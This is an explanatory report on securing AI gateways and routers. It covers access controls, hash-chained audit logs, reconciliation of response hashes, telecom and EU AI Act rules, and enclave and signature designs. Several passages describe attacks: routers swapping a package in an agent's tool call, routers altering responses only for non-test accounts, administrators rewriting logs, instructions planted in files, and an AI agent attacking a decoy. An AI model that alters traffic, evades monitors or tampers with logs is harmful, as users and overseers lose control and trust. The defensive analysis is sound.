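Automatic expiry ends access that staff forget to cancel. The master key that LiteLLM's staff never cancelled would have been useless to the October attacker if it had expired after thirty days. Expiry does not prevent misuse while access is still valid. In one NSA case, a member of the military searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access. A permission limited to his assigned targets might have blocked those searches. Permissions should also limit the number of records, since FBI staff could once run thousands of names under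 a single justification.

Two-person approval stops an employee from acting alone. It suits rare and powerful actions, such as exporting stored prompts or changing where the gateway sends requests. CALEA similarly requires a carrier employee to activate each tap, so the police can't start one by themselves.

This control failed in the October attack on LiteLLM, where one intruder held two engineers' access tokens. Requiring each approver to use a physical security key would make such an attack harder. Approvers can also become careless if they see too many requests. Aegis, the tool-call checker, shows a reviewer the tool's name, its full inputs and the signs of risk, but the reviewer can approve the call with one click, without reading these carefully.

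An outage at night may leave no time to find a second person to approve an action. As with emergency wiretaps, a gateway could let one administrator act immediately, while automatically alerting a colleague and requiring a review the next day. A dishonest administrator could still abuse this exception, but not without a colleague being alerted.

Organisations should also have different people order, carry out and audit each action. Otherwise one engineer could approve an export, perform it and delete the record. Telecom Italia's apparent failure to track its own IT staff left a similar gap. At a minimum, a gateway should send its logs to a system that the gateway's administrators can't edit. Separation fails if the people involved collude or all answer to a manager who wants the misuse to happen. A customer of a hosted gateway can divide these jobs among its own employees but has to trust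 the vendor to do the same.

### Deletion, verification and notice

Short retention limits how many past prompts a thief or a court can obtain. If a gateway deletes prompts after seven days instead of ninety, someone who copies the store once gets about 8% as many. But an intruder who stays in the system can still copy new prompts as they arrive, and a preservation order can override the deletion policy.

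Deleting all records quickly destroys evidence, as happened with Vodafone's transaction logs in Athens. The operator should delete the prompts early and keep the record of who opened them for much longer. That record should include the time, administrator, reason and approval for each access, but not the text of the prompt.

A company can stop criminals who have only a hacked police email account by confirming legal requests with the agency, using contact details the company found itself. A second employee can also review the request. Confirmation won't stop a real officer with a valid order and a bad motive. It also takes time, which matters if somebody's life is in danger, so a company needs staff who can do it at any hour. When they are unsure, they can release only the information the emergency requires.

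Notifying people when their records are opened alerts those most likely to recognise misuse. If an administrator opens a developer's prompts, the gateway could send the developer a message naming the administrator and giving the reason. If the reason was a fault the developer had never reported, the developer would know that something was wrong. These messages would probably also deter colleagues from looking out of curiosity.

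A company investigating theft by an employee may have to delay notifying the user, as sometimes happens with wiretaps. Someone outside the investigation should approve the delay and set an end date, or every investigation could become permanently secret. The notice should also go through a channel that the gateway's administrators don't control, since they could otherwise suppress it. These safeguards don't help when a court forbids the company to tell the user.

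### A log with three entries

Most of these controls rely on a trustworthy audit log. An ordinary log is a file that anyone with enough access can edit. A hash chain makes edits easier to detect.

A hash function turns any data into a short code called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Yuan and colleagues use the hash function SHA-256 in Aegis, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different inputs produce the same SHA-256 hash. Each hash in their log is computed from the new entry and the previous hash, which links the entries in order.

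Suppose Ana and Ben administer a gateway, and it records three events.

| Entry | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00: Ana gives Ben access to a developer's prompts for one hour | H1 = hash of entry 1 |
| 2 | 09:20: Ben exports the prompts | H2 = hash of entry 2 and H1 |
| 3 | 10:00: Ben's access expires | H3 = hash of entry 3 and H2 |

Ben wants to hide the export. If he just deletes entry 2, an auditor who hashes entry 3 together with H1 will get a value that doesn't match the H3 in the log. Changing the wording of entry 2 would cause a similar mismatch.

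But if Ben can rewrite the whole log, he can delete entry 2 and replace H3 with a new hash calculated from entry 3 and H1. The two remaining entries then form a valid chain, so an auditor who has only the log cannot tell that an entry was deleted.

The auditor can detect the deletion if the gateway sent H3 to an outside party at ten o'clock, because the log now ends in a different hash. A copy of H2 would also work, since H2 no longer appears in the chain, but a copy of H1 would not, because entry 1 is unchanged. The outside party must therefore hold the hash of the deleted entry or of a later one.

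Removing the most recent entry is even easier. If Ben deletes only entry 3, he has nothing to recalculate because the first two entries already form a valid chain. Only an outside copy of H3 would reveal the loss.

Aegis digitally signs every entry, using a separate key for each agent. Without the key, Ben couldn't produce a valid replacement for entry 3. Yuan and colleagues write that changing any entry afterwards invalidates the chain, which is true if the person making the change lacks the key. An intruder who controls the gateway might have the key, and removing entries from the end of the log doesn't require one. Aegis treats its gateway as trusted, so the log is better suited to investigating a misbehaving agent than a misbehaving administrator.

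The gateway also has to send its hashes out frequently. The AI agent that attacked Amazon's decoy finished in 12.7 minutes. If a gateway sent out a hash once an hour, an attack of that length starting at a random moment would have nearly a four in five chance of falling entirely between two hashes, and the attacker could rewrite the entries before anyone else held a hash that covered them. Sending one every second is practical, because a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes and a day's worth would total less than three megabytes. The recipient doesn't need to see the log itself.

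A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If Ben copied the prompts straight from the machine's memory, every hash would still be correct, but the log might show only that Ana gave him access and that the access later expired. The Athens intruders could disable a switch's transaction log, and the FBI did not track searches made with one of its filtering tools.

Separate records can help with this. The storage system can log each read, and the company's network can log large transfers, so Ben would have to evade several systems. The gateway can also write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens. A gap would then show that logging had stopped, though not what happened during it. None of these measures would stop a dishonest operator from writing a false entry and preserving it in the chain.

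### Comparing three sets of records

False entries are harder to maintain when other organisations keep records of the same events. In the `lodash` example, the model provider could store a hash of every response it sends, the client a hash of every response it receives, and the gateway a hash of every response as received and another as forwarded. Comparing these records is called reconciliation.

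In the table, A is the hash of the original command and B is the hash of the command with the hostile package.

| What the gateway does | Provider sent | Gateway says it received | Gateway says it forwarded | Client received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the original | A | A | A | A |
| Swaps the package and admits it | A | A | B | B |
| Swaps the package and claims to have forwarded the original | A | A | A | B |
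| Swaps the package and claims to have received the hostile version | A | B | B | B |

If the gateway alters a response, its records can match the provider's or the client's, but they can't match both unless they show the change. Comparing the records would also expose some rerouting. If the gateway sent the request to another company's model, the original provider would have no record of the response that the client received. A blocked response would appear in the provider's records but not in the client's.

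A mismatch shows where the records diverge, but not necessarily who is responsible. Malware on the developer's laptop could produce the mismatch in the third row of the table by changing the command after it arrived. If the gateway had to sign everything it forwarded, the developer could prove that the hostile command came from the gateway by producing the command with the gateway's signature.

Several practical problems would need solving:

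- Gateways that translate between providers' formats change the text of every response, so the parties would have to hash something that should stay constant, such as the tool's name and inputs.
- Each response needs an identifier that all three parties record, or nobody can tell which hashes belong together.
- Someone could hash a list of common commands and look for matches. Adding a secret random value to each response before hashing would prevent this, but the client and provider would need a way to share it.
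- The client must get the provider's hashes by a route that avoids the gateway, or the gateway could replace them too.

Providers would have to do extra work for people who may not be their direct customers, since the gateway often holds the account. But they would gain some protection from blame when a router damages their models' answers.

Comparing the hashes afterward would not stop the hostile package from being installed. The client could instead wait for the provider's hash before running a risky command, which would add a short delay. Even then, the comparison would not detect a gateway that copied every prompt and forwarded every response unchanged, because all four hashes would be identical.

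### Spot checks

A customer might prefer to check a sample of responses by hand. Suppose a gateway alters 0.1% of them at random. The chance that one check finds nothing is 0.999, so the chance that 100 checks find at least one alteration is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. That chance rises to about 63% with 1,000 checks and 95% with roughly 3,000.

If a company received 10,000 responses a day, about ten of them would be altered. If it checked 100 of them a day, it would take ten or eleven days on average to find an altered one. By then, about a hundred altered responses would have reached its agents.

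Attackers may also avoid the checks. Two of the routers that Liu and colleagues studied altered responses only under certain conditions. If a router recognised a test account and left its responses unaltered, checks from that account would find nothing, however many were run. The customer should therefore choose samples from real traffic after the responses have arrived, so that the router's operator can't know in advance which ones will be checked.

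Software can compare every pair of hashes with little computation, so there is little reason to check only a sample. Sampling is more useful for work that needs a person, such as deciding whether an administrator had a good reason to open a prompt, though a company with few such events could review them all.

### What the law requires

American rules on access controls and audit records mostly concern the security of telephone networks, while the EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs.

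| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA section 105 and the rules under it | Telecoms carriers | Authorisation and a carrier employee's action for each intercept, with accurate records | In force |
| The FCC's January 2025 ruling | The same carriers | Basic security measures across the company's network | Withdrawn in November 2025 |
| Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act | Telecoms companies that choose to take part | Best practices and optional certification | Bill before the Senate |
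| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs, normally kept for at least six months | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

CALEA probably does not cover most AI gateways, but the American dispute over the law is still relevant because it concerns whether a duty to control interception includes a duty to secure everything around it.

### American telecom rules after Salt Typhoon

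The FCC adopted its ruling on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. The commission read the words "shall ensure" in section 105 to mean that carriers must prevent every unauthorised interception, including by foreign hackers. The FCC (2025) later withdrew the ruling in an order that lists the measures it had expected carriers to take, including changing default passwords, requiring more than a password to log in, limiting access by role and fixing known software flaws.

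The ruling applied these measures to the whole company, on the grounds that even a well-protected switch would be vulnerable if hackers could reach it from a poorly protected part of the network. This fits what happened at the two carriers where hackers moved into the CALEA system from elsewhere.

Three industry groups asked the FCC to reconsider its ruling. EPIC (2025) opposed the request and met the FCC in July to support the ruling, along with staff from the consumer group Public Knowledge and the free-market think tank R Street Institute. On 20 November the commission voted 2–1 to withdraw the ruling.

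GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026) sets out the FCC's reasons. The FCC read section 105 more narrowly and objected that the ruling treated access to stored data as interception, when courts had limited that term to communications acquired during transmission. It also thought cooperation with carriers would work better than a single set of requirements.

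The legal objections have some force, because a sentence about who may activate a wiretap is an uncertain basis for a general security law, and the commission issued the ruling without asking for public comment. The practical objection in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), that carriers need "agility" to deal with complex threats, is weaker. Replacing default passwords has been good advice for decades, and a rule requiring it would not go out of date quickly.

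The FCC's draft withdrawal order, published in October 2025, lists what carriers had agreed to do since Salt Typhoon, including patching faster, reviewing access controls and sharing more information about threats. These could be real improvements, but the commitments are voluntary and carriers could presumably drop them. The industry had made similar assurances in an April 2022 filing, more than two years before the public learned of Salt Typhoon. The FCC cites that filing for its statement that many wireless carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, say they follow practices in line with a federal cybersecurity framework.

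The withdrawal left the older duties in place. GAO explains that the FCC's rules must require carriers to supervise the employees involved, prevent unauthorised interception and keep secure, accurate records of all interceptions, authorised or not. Carriers must also submit their policies to the commission. But a carrier can record only the unauthorised interceptions it knows about.

The FCC's procedure for withdrawing the ruling is also disputed. In July 2026, GAO concluded that the withdrawal was itself a rule, which the FCC should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The FCC had not done so because it considered the withdrawal a decision in a particular case. Opponents of the withdrawal can now challenge it on procedural grounds, but GAO did not examine whether the FCC was right about CALEA.

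In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, proposed a voluntary alternative. Starks (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that a group from government and industry would have 18 months to write best practices for telecoms companies. The group would review the practices every two years or after a major incident. Companies could also ask independent assessors to certify them.

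Certification would be better than companies describing their own security, because an outsider would check it. But a carrier with poor security could decline to take part, so the scheme would probably work best if large customers, such as government departments, refused to buy from uncertified carriers.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee advanced it on 18 November while Democrats boycotted the meeting (Johnson, 2026, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*). Democrats take control of the committee in January. If the bill has not passed before the new Congress begins, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

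### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the logs must also include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result.

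According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider of a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data-protection rules, specify otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

The European Union postponed these duties shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

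White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the high-risk purposes, which include employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A gateway that carries only a coding agent's requests would usually fall outside the logging duties. If a company used an agent to screen job applicants, the duties would probably apply to the screening system, and the gateway might hold some of the most useful records. But providers and deployers only have to keep logs "under their control". It may be unclear whether that includes logs held by a gateway vendor, so a careful deployer would settle this in its contract.

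Article 12 also doesn't require anyone outside the company to hold a copy or a hash of the logs, so a company could keep them for six months and still be able to rewrite them.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from poor human oversight. This is a proposed interpretation of the law, not a settled requirement. The paper identifies a real weakness, since a log entry that a reviewer approved a command doesn't show whether the reviewer understood it. Recording more of what reviewers do would help, but would also mean watching employees more closely.

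### Who should audit a gateway

An auditor needs to be independent of the people who run the gateway and able to get evidence without relying on them. A company's own auditors can meet this standard if they report to the board and the gateway's managers can't dismiss them. At Telecom Italia, internal auditors helped uncover the misuse of call records. Internal auditors are less convincing when senior management may have ordered the misuse, or when customers need assurance about a vendor.

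Outside firms have a different conflict of interest, because an assessor that the vendor chooses and pays may be reluctant to risk losing the contract. Customers could reduce this problem by choosing the firm jointly or requiring the vendor to publish the full findings. Public authorities don't depend on the vendor for business. Under the EU's amending regulation, the AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, can order companies it supervises to retain data and can appoint independent auditors. The office may use what it collects only to enforce the act. Its authority covers certain systems from the developers of general-purpose models and those in very large online platforms and search engines, so many gateway vendors will fall outside its authority.

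A government auditor is a poor choice for checking secret government access. The Justice Department lawyers who audited the FBI's searches worked in the same department as the FBI, but they reported violations to a court and to Congress. A gateway vendor that receives secret orders would need a similar arrangement, in which a judge or an independent regulator can compare the orders with the vendor's access log.

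Companies need to test their auditors. A company could plant 20 improper accesses in its logs, without telling the auditors which ones, and count how many they found. If they found 12, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. Finding 12 genuine cases in the same period would suggest a true total of roughly 15 to 33. This estimate would be rough, because planted cases might be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but the NSA's list of 12 cases came with no such estimate.

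### When the log is the target

Audit logs also attract attackers. A full log of prompts, tool calls and results may contain passwords, source code and customers' data from months of work, which an intruder could steal without capturing the gateway. Even a log without text can be valuable, as the theft of phone numbers from the FBI shows. A competitor could learn from a gateway's access records which teams were using agents, when they were busy and which incidents the company was investigating.

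Attackers may also want to damage the log. They could delete entries, fill the storage so that old entries disappear, or generate so many alerts that nobody notices the important one. Copying the log to a separate system protects against deletion but gives attackers another place to steal it from.

A company can limit both risks by splitting the records. The long-term log would hold the identities, times, reasons and hashes, while a separate store would hold the encrypted text for a few days. The gateway's administrators would not have the key to that store. After the text was deleted, a developer who had kept a copy of a disputed response could still show that it matched the hash in the log. If nobody had kept a copy, investigators would know that the response had existed and who had opened it, but not its contents.

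## Gateways that cannot read or alter traffic

Access controls and audit logs restrain people who could otherwise read or change everything that passes through a gateway. Several designs published in 2026 take those powers away from the operator. A signature from the model provider can expose an altered response, and special hardware or shared encryption keys can stop the operator from reading the traffic. The drawback is that many companies want their gateway to read traffic to catch leaks and attacks.

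### Signing one tool call

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The provider creates signatures with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a public key that anyone can use to check them. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add signatures to the formats that AI services already use. For the developer with the failing build, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The client sends the prompt along with a fresh random number and a request for a signed response.
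2. The gateway attaches its own account key and forwards the request.
3. The model produces the tool call `npm install lodash`. The provider hashes the request, including the random number, and hashes the response. It signs the two hashes together.
4. The gateway forwards the response and the signature.
5. The client hashes the request it sent and the response it received, then checks them against the signature, using a public key it obtained directly from the provider. It runs the command only if everything matches.

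If the gateway changes `lodash` to the name of a hostile package, the response no longer matches its signed hash, and the gateway can't sign a new hash without the provider's private key. An altered prompt fails the check too. If the gateway reroutes the request to another company's model, the response won't have a signature from the provider the client expected. The random number stops the gateway from reusing an old signed response.

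The gateway could also delete the signature, so the client has to reject unsigned responses. Guan's format lets the client mark the signature as required, but a dishonest gateway could remove that mark too.

There are often good reasons for a gateway to change a message, such as adding a tracking number. Guan lets the client choose which parts of the request the signature covers. The client can also list fields that it left empty, so that a gateway can't fill one with its own instructions undetected. For larger changes, such as translating a response or removing personal data, each approved gateway signs a receipt that links the version it received to the version it sent. The receipts show which gateway made a change but not whether the change was reasonable. A malicious gateway on the approved list could swap the package, sign a receipt and pass the check.

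Timing is another difficulty, because responses usually arrive in pieces and the signature for the whole response comes at the end. A client that runs a command as soon as it arrives may not yet have a signature to check. Guan lets the provider sign checkpoints along the way, but only if no gateway has changed the response.

None of this hides anything from the operator, who can still copy every prompt. The signature also doesn't show which model the provider ran or whether the command was a good idea.

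### Who signs responses now

No major provider appears to sign its ordinary responses in a way that clients can check. Liu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. Crosley says in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the team recommended signed responses as the fix.

Some providers send what they call signatures, but the client can't use them to verify a command. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* describes a signature on the model's reasoning, which Anthropic checks when the client sends the reasoning back. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted values that accompany tool calls, which Google checks when the client returns them. A gateway could show the client the hostile package name, then restore `lodash` before returning the conversation to the provider.

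At least one smaller provider goes further. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* says that every response from its EigenAI service carries a signature that clients can check. The signature covers the network, model, prompt and output, joined with no separators. This seems risky because the signed text doesn't show where the prompt ends and the output begins. A gateway could add a sentence to the end of the prompt, then present it to the client as the start of the model's answer, and the joined text would be identical. Guan's design avoids this problem by hashing the request and response separately.

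The large providers could probably sign their outputs. meawoppl (2026) argues in *Sign your outputs* that the necessary infrastructure already exists. Signing takes little computing time, about a tenth of a millisecond in one of the prototypes described below. Protecting the key is harder. When a user asked OpenAI for signed responses in the forum thread *Feature request*, another user replied that thousands of servers in many data centres would need access to the key. The first user suggested that a separate, better-protected service could do the signing, which sounds workable. The second user also asked how signatures would make OpenAI more money. Incentives may be the bigger obstacle, since much of the benefit would go to other companies' customers.

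### A gateway sealed in an enclave

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, a gateway that needs no help from the provider, in response to the study that found routers inserting malicious code. It is unrelated to the Aegis tool-call checker. AEGIS handles plain text in an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer that the machine's own operator can't read or change. Everything else, including billing and account management, stays on the operator's ordinary machine, known as the host.

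The client has to know what code is in the enclave before trusting it. The operator publishes the source code and records each release in a public log that only allows additions. The client's owner, or the owner's coding agent, reads and builds the code. The resulting build should have the same hash as the operator's. The client saves this hash, called the measurement.

The developer's request then passes through these steps:

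1. A small program on the developer's machine sends the enclave a random number.
2. The enclave returns an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate for this connection.
3. The program compares the measurement with the saved one. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
4. If the check succeeds, the program encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.
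5. The host picks an account and a provider by name, and supplies the account's key. The enclave finds the provider's address in a list built into its code, so the host can't send the prompt to an address of its own.
6. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged, returns the response unchanged and reports the number of tokens to the host for billing.

The host sees only ciphertext where an ordinary gateway would see the install command. It still learns who sent the request, which provider and account handled it, how large the messages were and how long everything took.

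According to Xie and colleagues, other enclave gateways let clients verify the enclave only after they have sent the prompt. By then a fake enclave would already have the text. Customers can also skip part of the check. Phala's *Verify signature*, the documentation for one such service, warns that a successful check shows that reviewed code is running only if the customer enforces an independently obtained list of approved versions.

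### Tests of the sealed gateway

The code that handles plain text is 851 lines long, short enough for one person to read. A broader count gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. Both counts exclude the enclave toolkit, the base software image and the build tools, any of which could also contain a flaw. Xie and colleagues expect the wider community to check those once for everyone.

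They also planted ten violations of the code's security rules to test whether coding agents could audit it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. Even a perfect score on ten is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 69%, at the 95% confidence level. A developer who deliberately hid a weakness might also hide it better than the researchers did.

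The gateway added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. An ordinary process running the same code added 3.7 milliseconds, so sealing added about two milliseconds. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request, which might contain images. Opening a verified connection took another 12 milliseconds, once per session. Most users wouldn't notice these delays.

Xie and colleagues tested four attacks on an ordinary gateway and on their sealed one: rewriting a tool call, swapping a package name, rewriting only under certain conditions, and searching the traffic for secrets. All four worked on the ordinary gateway, and none worked on the sealed one. They also had the host try to redirect prompts and use an unapproved provider, and these attempts failed too.

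A perfect score means more here than it does for a filter such as the Aegis checker, which has to recognise each attack. The sealed gateway's operator doesn't have the text, so finding a cleverer way to rewrite it wouldn't help. The result depends on the hardware and the audited code working as intended. Xie and colleagues assumed this in proving their security claims, and they haven't yet verified by machine that the code leaks nothing.

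### Attacks outside the seal

The design assumes an honest provider. It also can't protect the developer if the model itself produces a harmful tool call, for example because someone planted instructions in a file it read. The enclave would deliver that call unchanged.

Xie and colleagues also don't try to defend the hardware against side channels. These are indirect signs, such as timing or power use, from which an attacker can work out what a computer is processing. Researchers have used them to extract secrets from other kinds of enclave.

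The size and timing of encrypted messages also leak information. Earlier research reconstructed text from the lengths of the pieces in a streamed response. Xie and colleagues point out that a gateway's operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper, because the operator handles every connection and can use its own accounts to produce training examples. The enclave could hide message lengths with padding that the host couldn't turn off, but the prototype doesn't pad messages.

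The operator can still block requests or send them to a different account or provider on the built-in list. The user also has to trust the company behind the hardware. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so a British developer using it would still have to trust Amazon.

### TrustedARI and route contracts

*TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids enclaves by having the client and the gateway act together as one customer of the provider. Each holds half of the key that encrypts the request, and neither half works alone. They use secure multiparty computation to combine the client's prompt and the gateway's account key into an encrypted request, without revealing either input to the other party. The request looks like any other to the provider.

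The gateway later sends its half of the response key to the client, so only the client can read the response. A client could then underreport the tokens it used and be billed too little. To prevent this, the client supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the reported number matches the encrypted response, without revealing the rest of the response.

Hiding the inputs added 0.19 seconds of computing and 0.58 megabytes of communication. Li and colleagues report these as increases of about 14% and 1.4%, which implies totals of roughly 1.5 seconds and 43 megabytes, far more than the enclave requires. A more serious limitation is that the design assumes both sides follow the protocol, even if they are curious or greedy. The routers that inserted malicious code might not follow it. Li and colleagues discuss extending the design to cover participants who break the rules.

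*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* also uses enclaves but focuses on rerouting. The client sends the enclave a contract stating which models may answer first, which may serve as fallbacks and after what kind of failure, how many attempts are allowed, and at what price. The operator has its own policy, and the enclave permits only what both the contract and the policy allow.

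Suppose the contract specifies model A, with model B as a fallback only if A times out. The enclave may not choose B first to save money. When the response ends, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the tokens used, the charge and a hash of the response. The client rejects the result if the record shows that B answered without A failing first. An agent can read the response as it arrives, but should wait for this record before doing anything irreversible.

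The record slightly weakens privacy because it includes a hash of the request. An operator who suspected that the prompt was one of two possibilities could hash both and see which one matched. The software added about 0.44 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, but this was measured on a single computer without an enclave. A version in Amazon's enclaves completed 30 live requests, but each had only one permitted route, so fallbacks were tested only with simulated providers.

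| Design | Hidden from the operator | What the client can check | What providers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-signed responses | Nothing | That the response is the one the provider signed for this request | Sign every response |
| Sealed gateway | Prompts, tool calls, results and responses | That the approved code is running, before sending anything | Nothing |
| TrustedARI | The same, except for billing details | That the right provider answered and nobody altered the exchange | Nothing |
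| Route contracts | The same, plus the providers' account keys | Which routes the enclave tried, the charge and the complete response | Nothing |

All four designs rely on an honest provider, and none stops the operator from blocking requests. The choice between the two enclave designs depends on how much the gateway needs to do. Route contracts give the client more control over rerouting and let the gateway adapt requests for different providers, but the client must trust code that changes messages. Xie and colleagues' enclave never changes messages, so it is easier to audit but cannot translate between formats.

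The three designs that require nothing from providers could spread sooner if operators want them. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that protections have to suit the incentives of users, routers and providers, and proposes adding them in stages that each bring an immediate benefit. An honest operator has some reason to adopt a seal, since it lets customers distinguish the operator's router from a dishonest competitor's, but an operator that makes money from its customers' prompts has a strong reason not to adopt one.

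### Sealing against monitoring

A gateway that can't read traffic can't look for attacks in it. It couldn't stop the support agent from uploading a company's logs, remove a customer's card number from a prompt or keep a record of what an agent did. It could still enforce a spending limit, because it sees token counts, and it could cut off a misbehaving agent if staff found out about the misbehavior some other way.

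Sealing a gateway stops its operator from inspecting traffic, and how much that matters depends on who the operator is. Sealing suits third-party routers well, because few of their customers want the operator to inspect their prompts. But a company may have installed its own gateway mainly to inspect traffic.

The provider or a user-controlled checker on the client could do some of the monitoring instead. For a company, though, checks on the developer's laptop are weaker than checks at a gateway, because an agent or intruder that has taken over the laptop may be able to turn them off.

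A company could also combine both kinds of gateway, using its own to read and check traffic before sending it through a sealed third-party router. The router's operator would learn very little, but the company's gateway would still be an interception chokepoint.

### A published rule inside the enclave

A possible compromise is to put the monitoring inside the enclave. Suppose the enclave's code includes a rule that blocks any command to install a package that is not on the company's approved list. The enclave would decrypt the response, check the package name against the list, and forward or withhold the command. The operator would receive only an alert with the time and the category. Because the rule is part of the measured code, the developer's machine could confirm which rule was running before sending a prompt.

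Neither of the enclave papers tests content monitoring, so it is uncertain how well this would work. Checking packages against a list takes little code, but judging whether an upload fits the user's intent would probably require a language model. Attestation could show which model the enclave was running but not what that model would flag, and nobody can learn that by reading the model's code.

Publishing the rule also helps attackers, who can test their commands against it in private. The operator could publish only a hash of the rule and let independent auditors read the full text. Users would then know that the rule hadn't changed since the audit, but would have to take the auditors' word for what it does. Public rules are better when secrecy adds little protection, as with a list of approved packages.

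Alerts can leak information too. An operator who can write any rule can flag every message containing a particular name. Each alert, or absence of one, shows whether the text matches the rule. Twenty such yes-or-no results can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to identify a six-digit code. Agents make this easier because they usually resend the earlier conversation with each new request, so an operator could keep changing the rule and test the same text repeatedly. A rule that only blocks has the same weakness, since the host can see which requests failed.

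### Who may change the rule

If a gateway's rule is part of the enclave's code, any change to the rule produces a new measurement, and clients refuse to connect until they have accepted it. This is the safest arrangement, but it is slow when a new attack is spreading. Xie and colleagues note that a client can instead accept any new version signed by a key it already trusts. This is more convenient, but it lets whoever holds the key change the rule.

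The rule could also arrive separately as a signed instruction, as the operator's policy does in the design with route contracts. The operator could then update the rule in seconds without changing the measurement, so a client that checked only the measurement wouldn't notice. The route-contract design limits this danger for routing by also requiring the client's agreement. Monitoring could work the same way, with the enclave reporting only the categories that both the operator and the customer had approved.

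A sensible design would hard-code the alert format but allow faster changes to the list of triggers. Even if someone added a bad rule, the enclave could then send out only a category and a time, and the code could also limit the number of alerts per day. Changes to the list could require signatures from both the vendor and the customer and appear in the public log. Emergency rules could take effect immediately but expire after a few days.

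The customer should normally receive the alerts, encrypted so that the vendor can't read them. If the rule catches a swapped package, the developer should see the alert too, unless the employer is investigating that developer. The vendor rarely needs more than a total count to bill for the service or find faults.

### A compelled new version

An enclave doesn't stop a state from ordering the vendor to release a version with an extra rule, but it makes the order harder to keep secret. The new version would have a new measurement, so clients that accept only the old one would stop connecting. The vendor also couldn't quietly give one targeted developer a special version, because clients reject any release that isn't in the public log.

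This protection works only if someone reviews new versions. Many customers would probably accept them automatically, and an administrator whose agents had all stopped working might approve an update without reading it. The vendor could also disguise the change as an ordinary programming mistake, which an auditor might miss. If rules arrived as signed instructions, a state could demand a signature without requiring a change to the code. Requiring the customer's signature as well would help, unless the state could compel the customer too.

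The state could also order the vendor to close the sealed service, or turn to a different company. The hardware maker might be able to sign a false attestation, and the supplier of the program on the developer's machine could issue an update that skips the check. The state would need neither if it only wanted to read the prompts, because the model provider still receives them in plain text.
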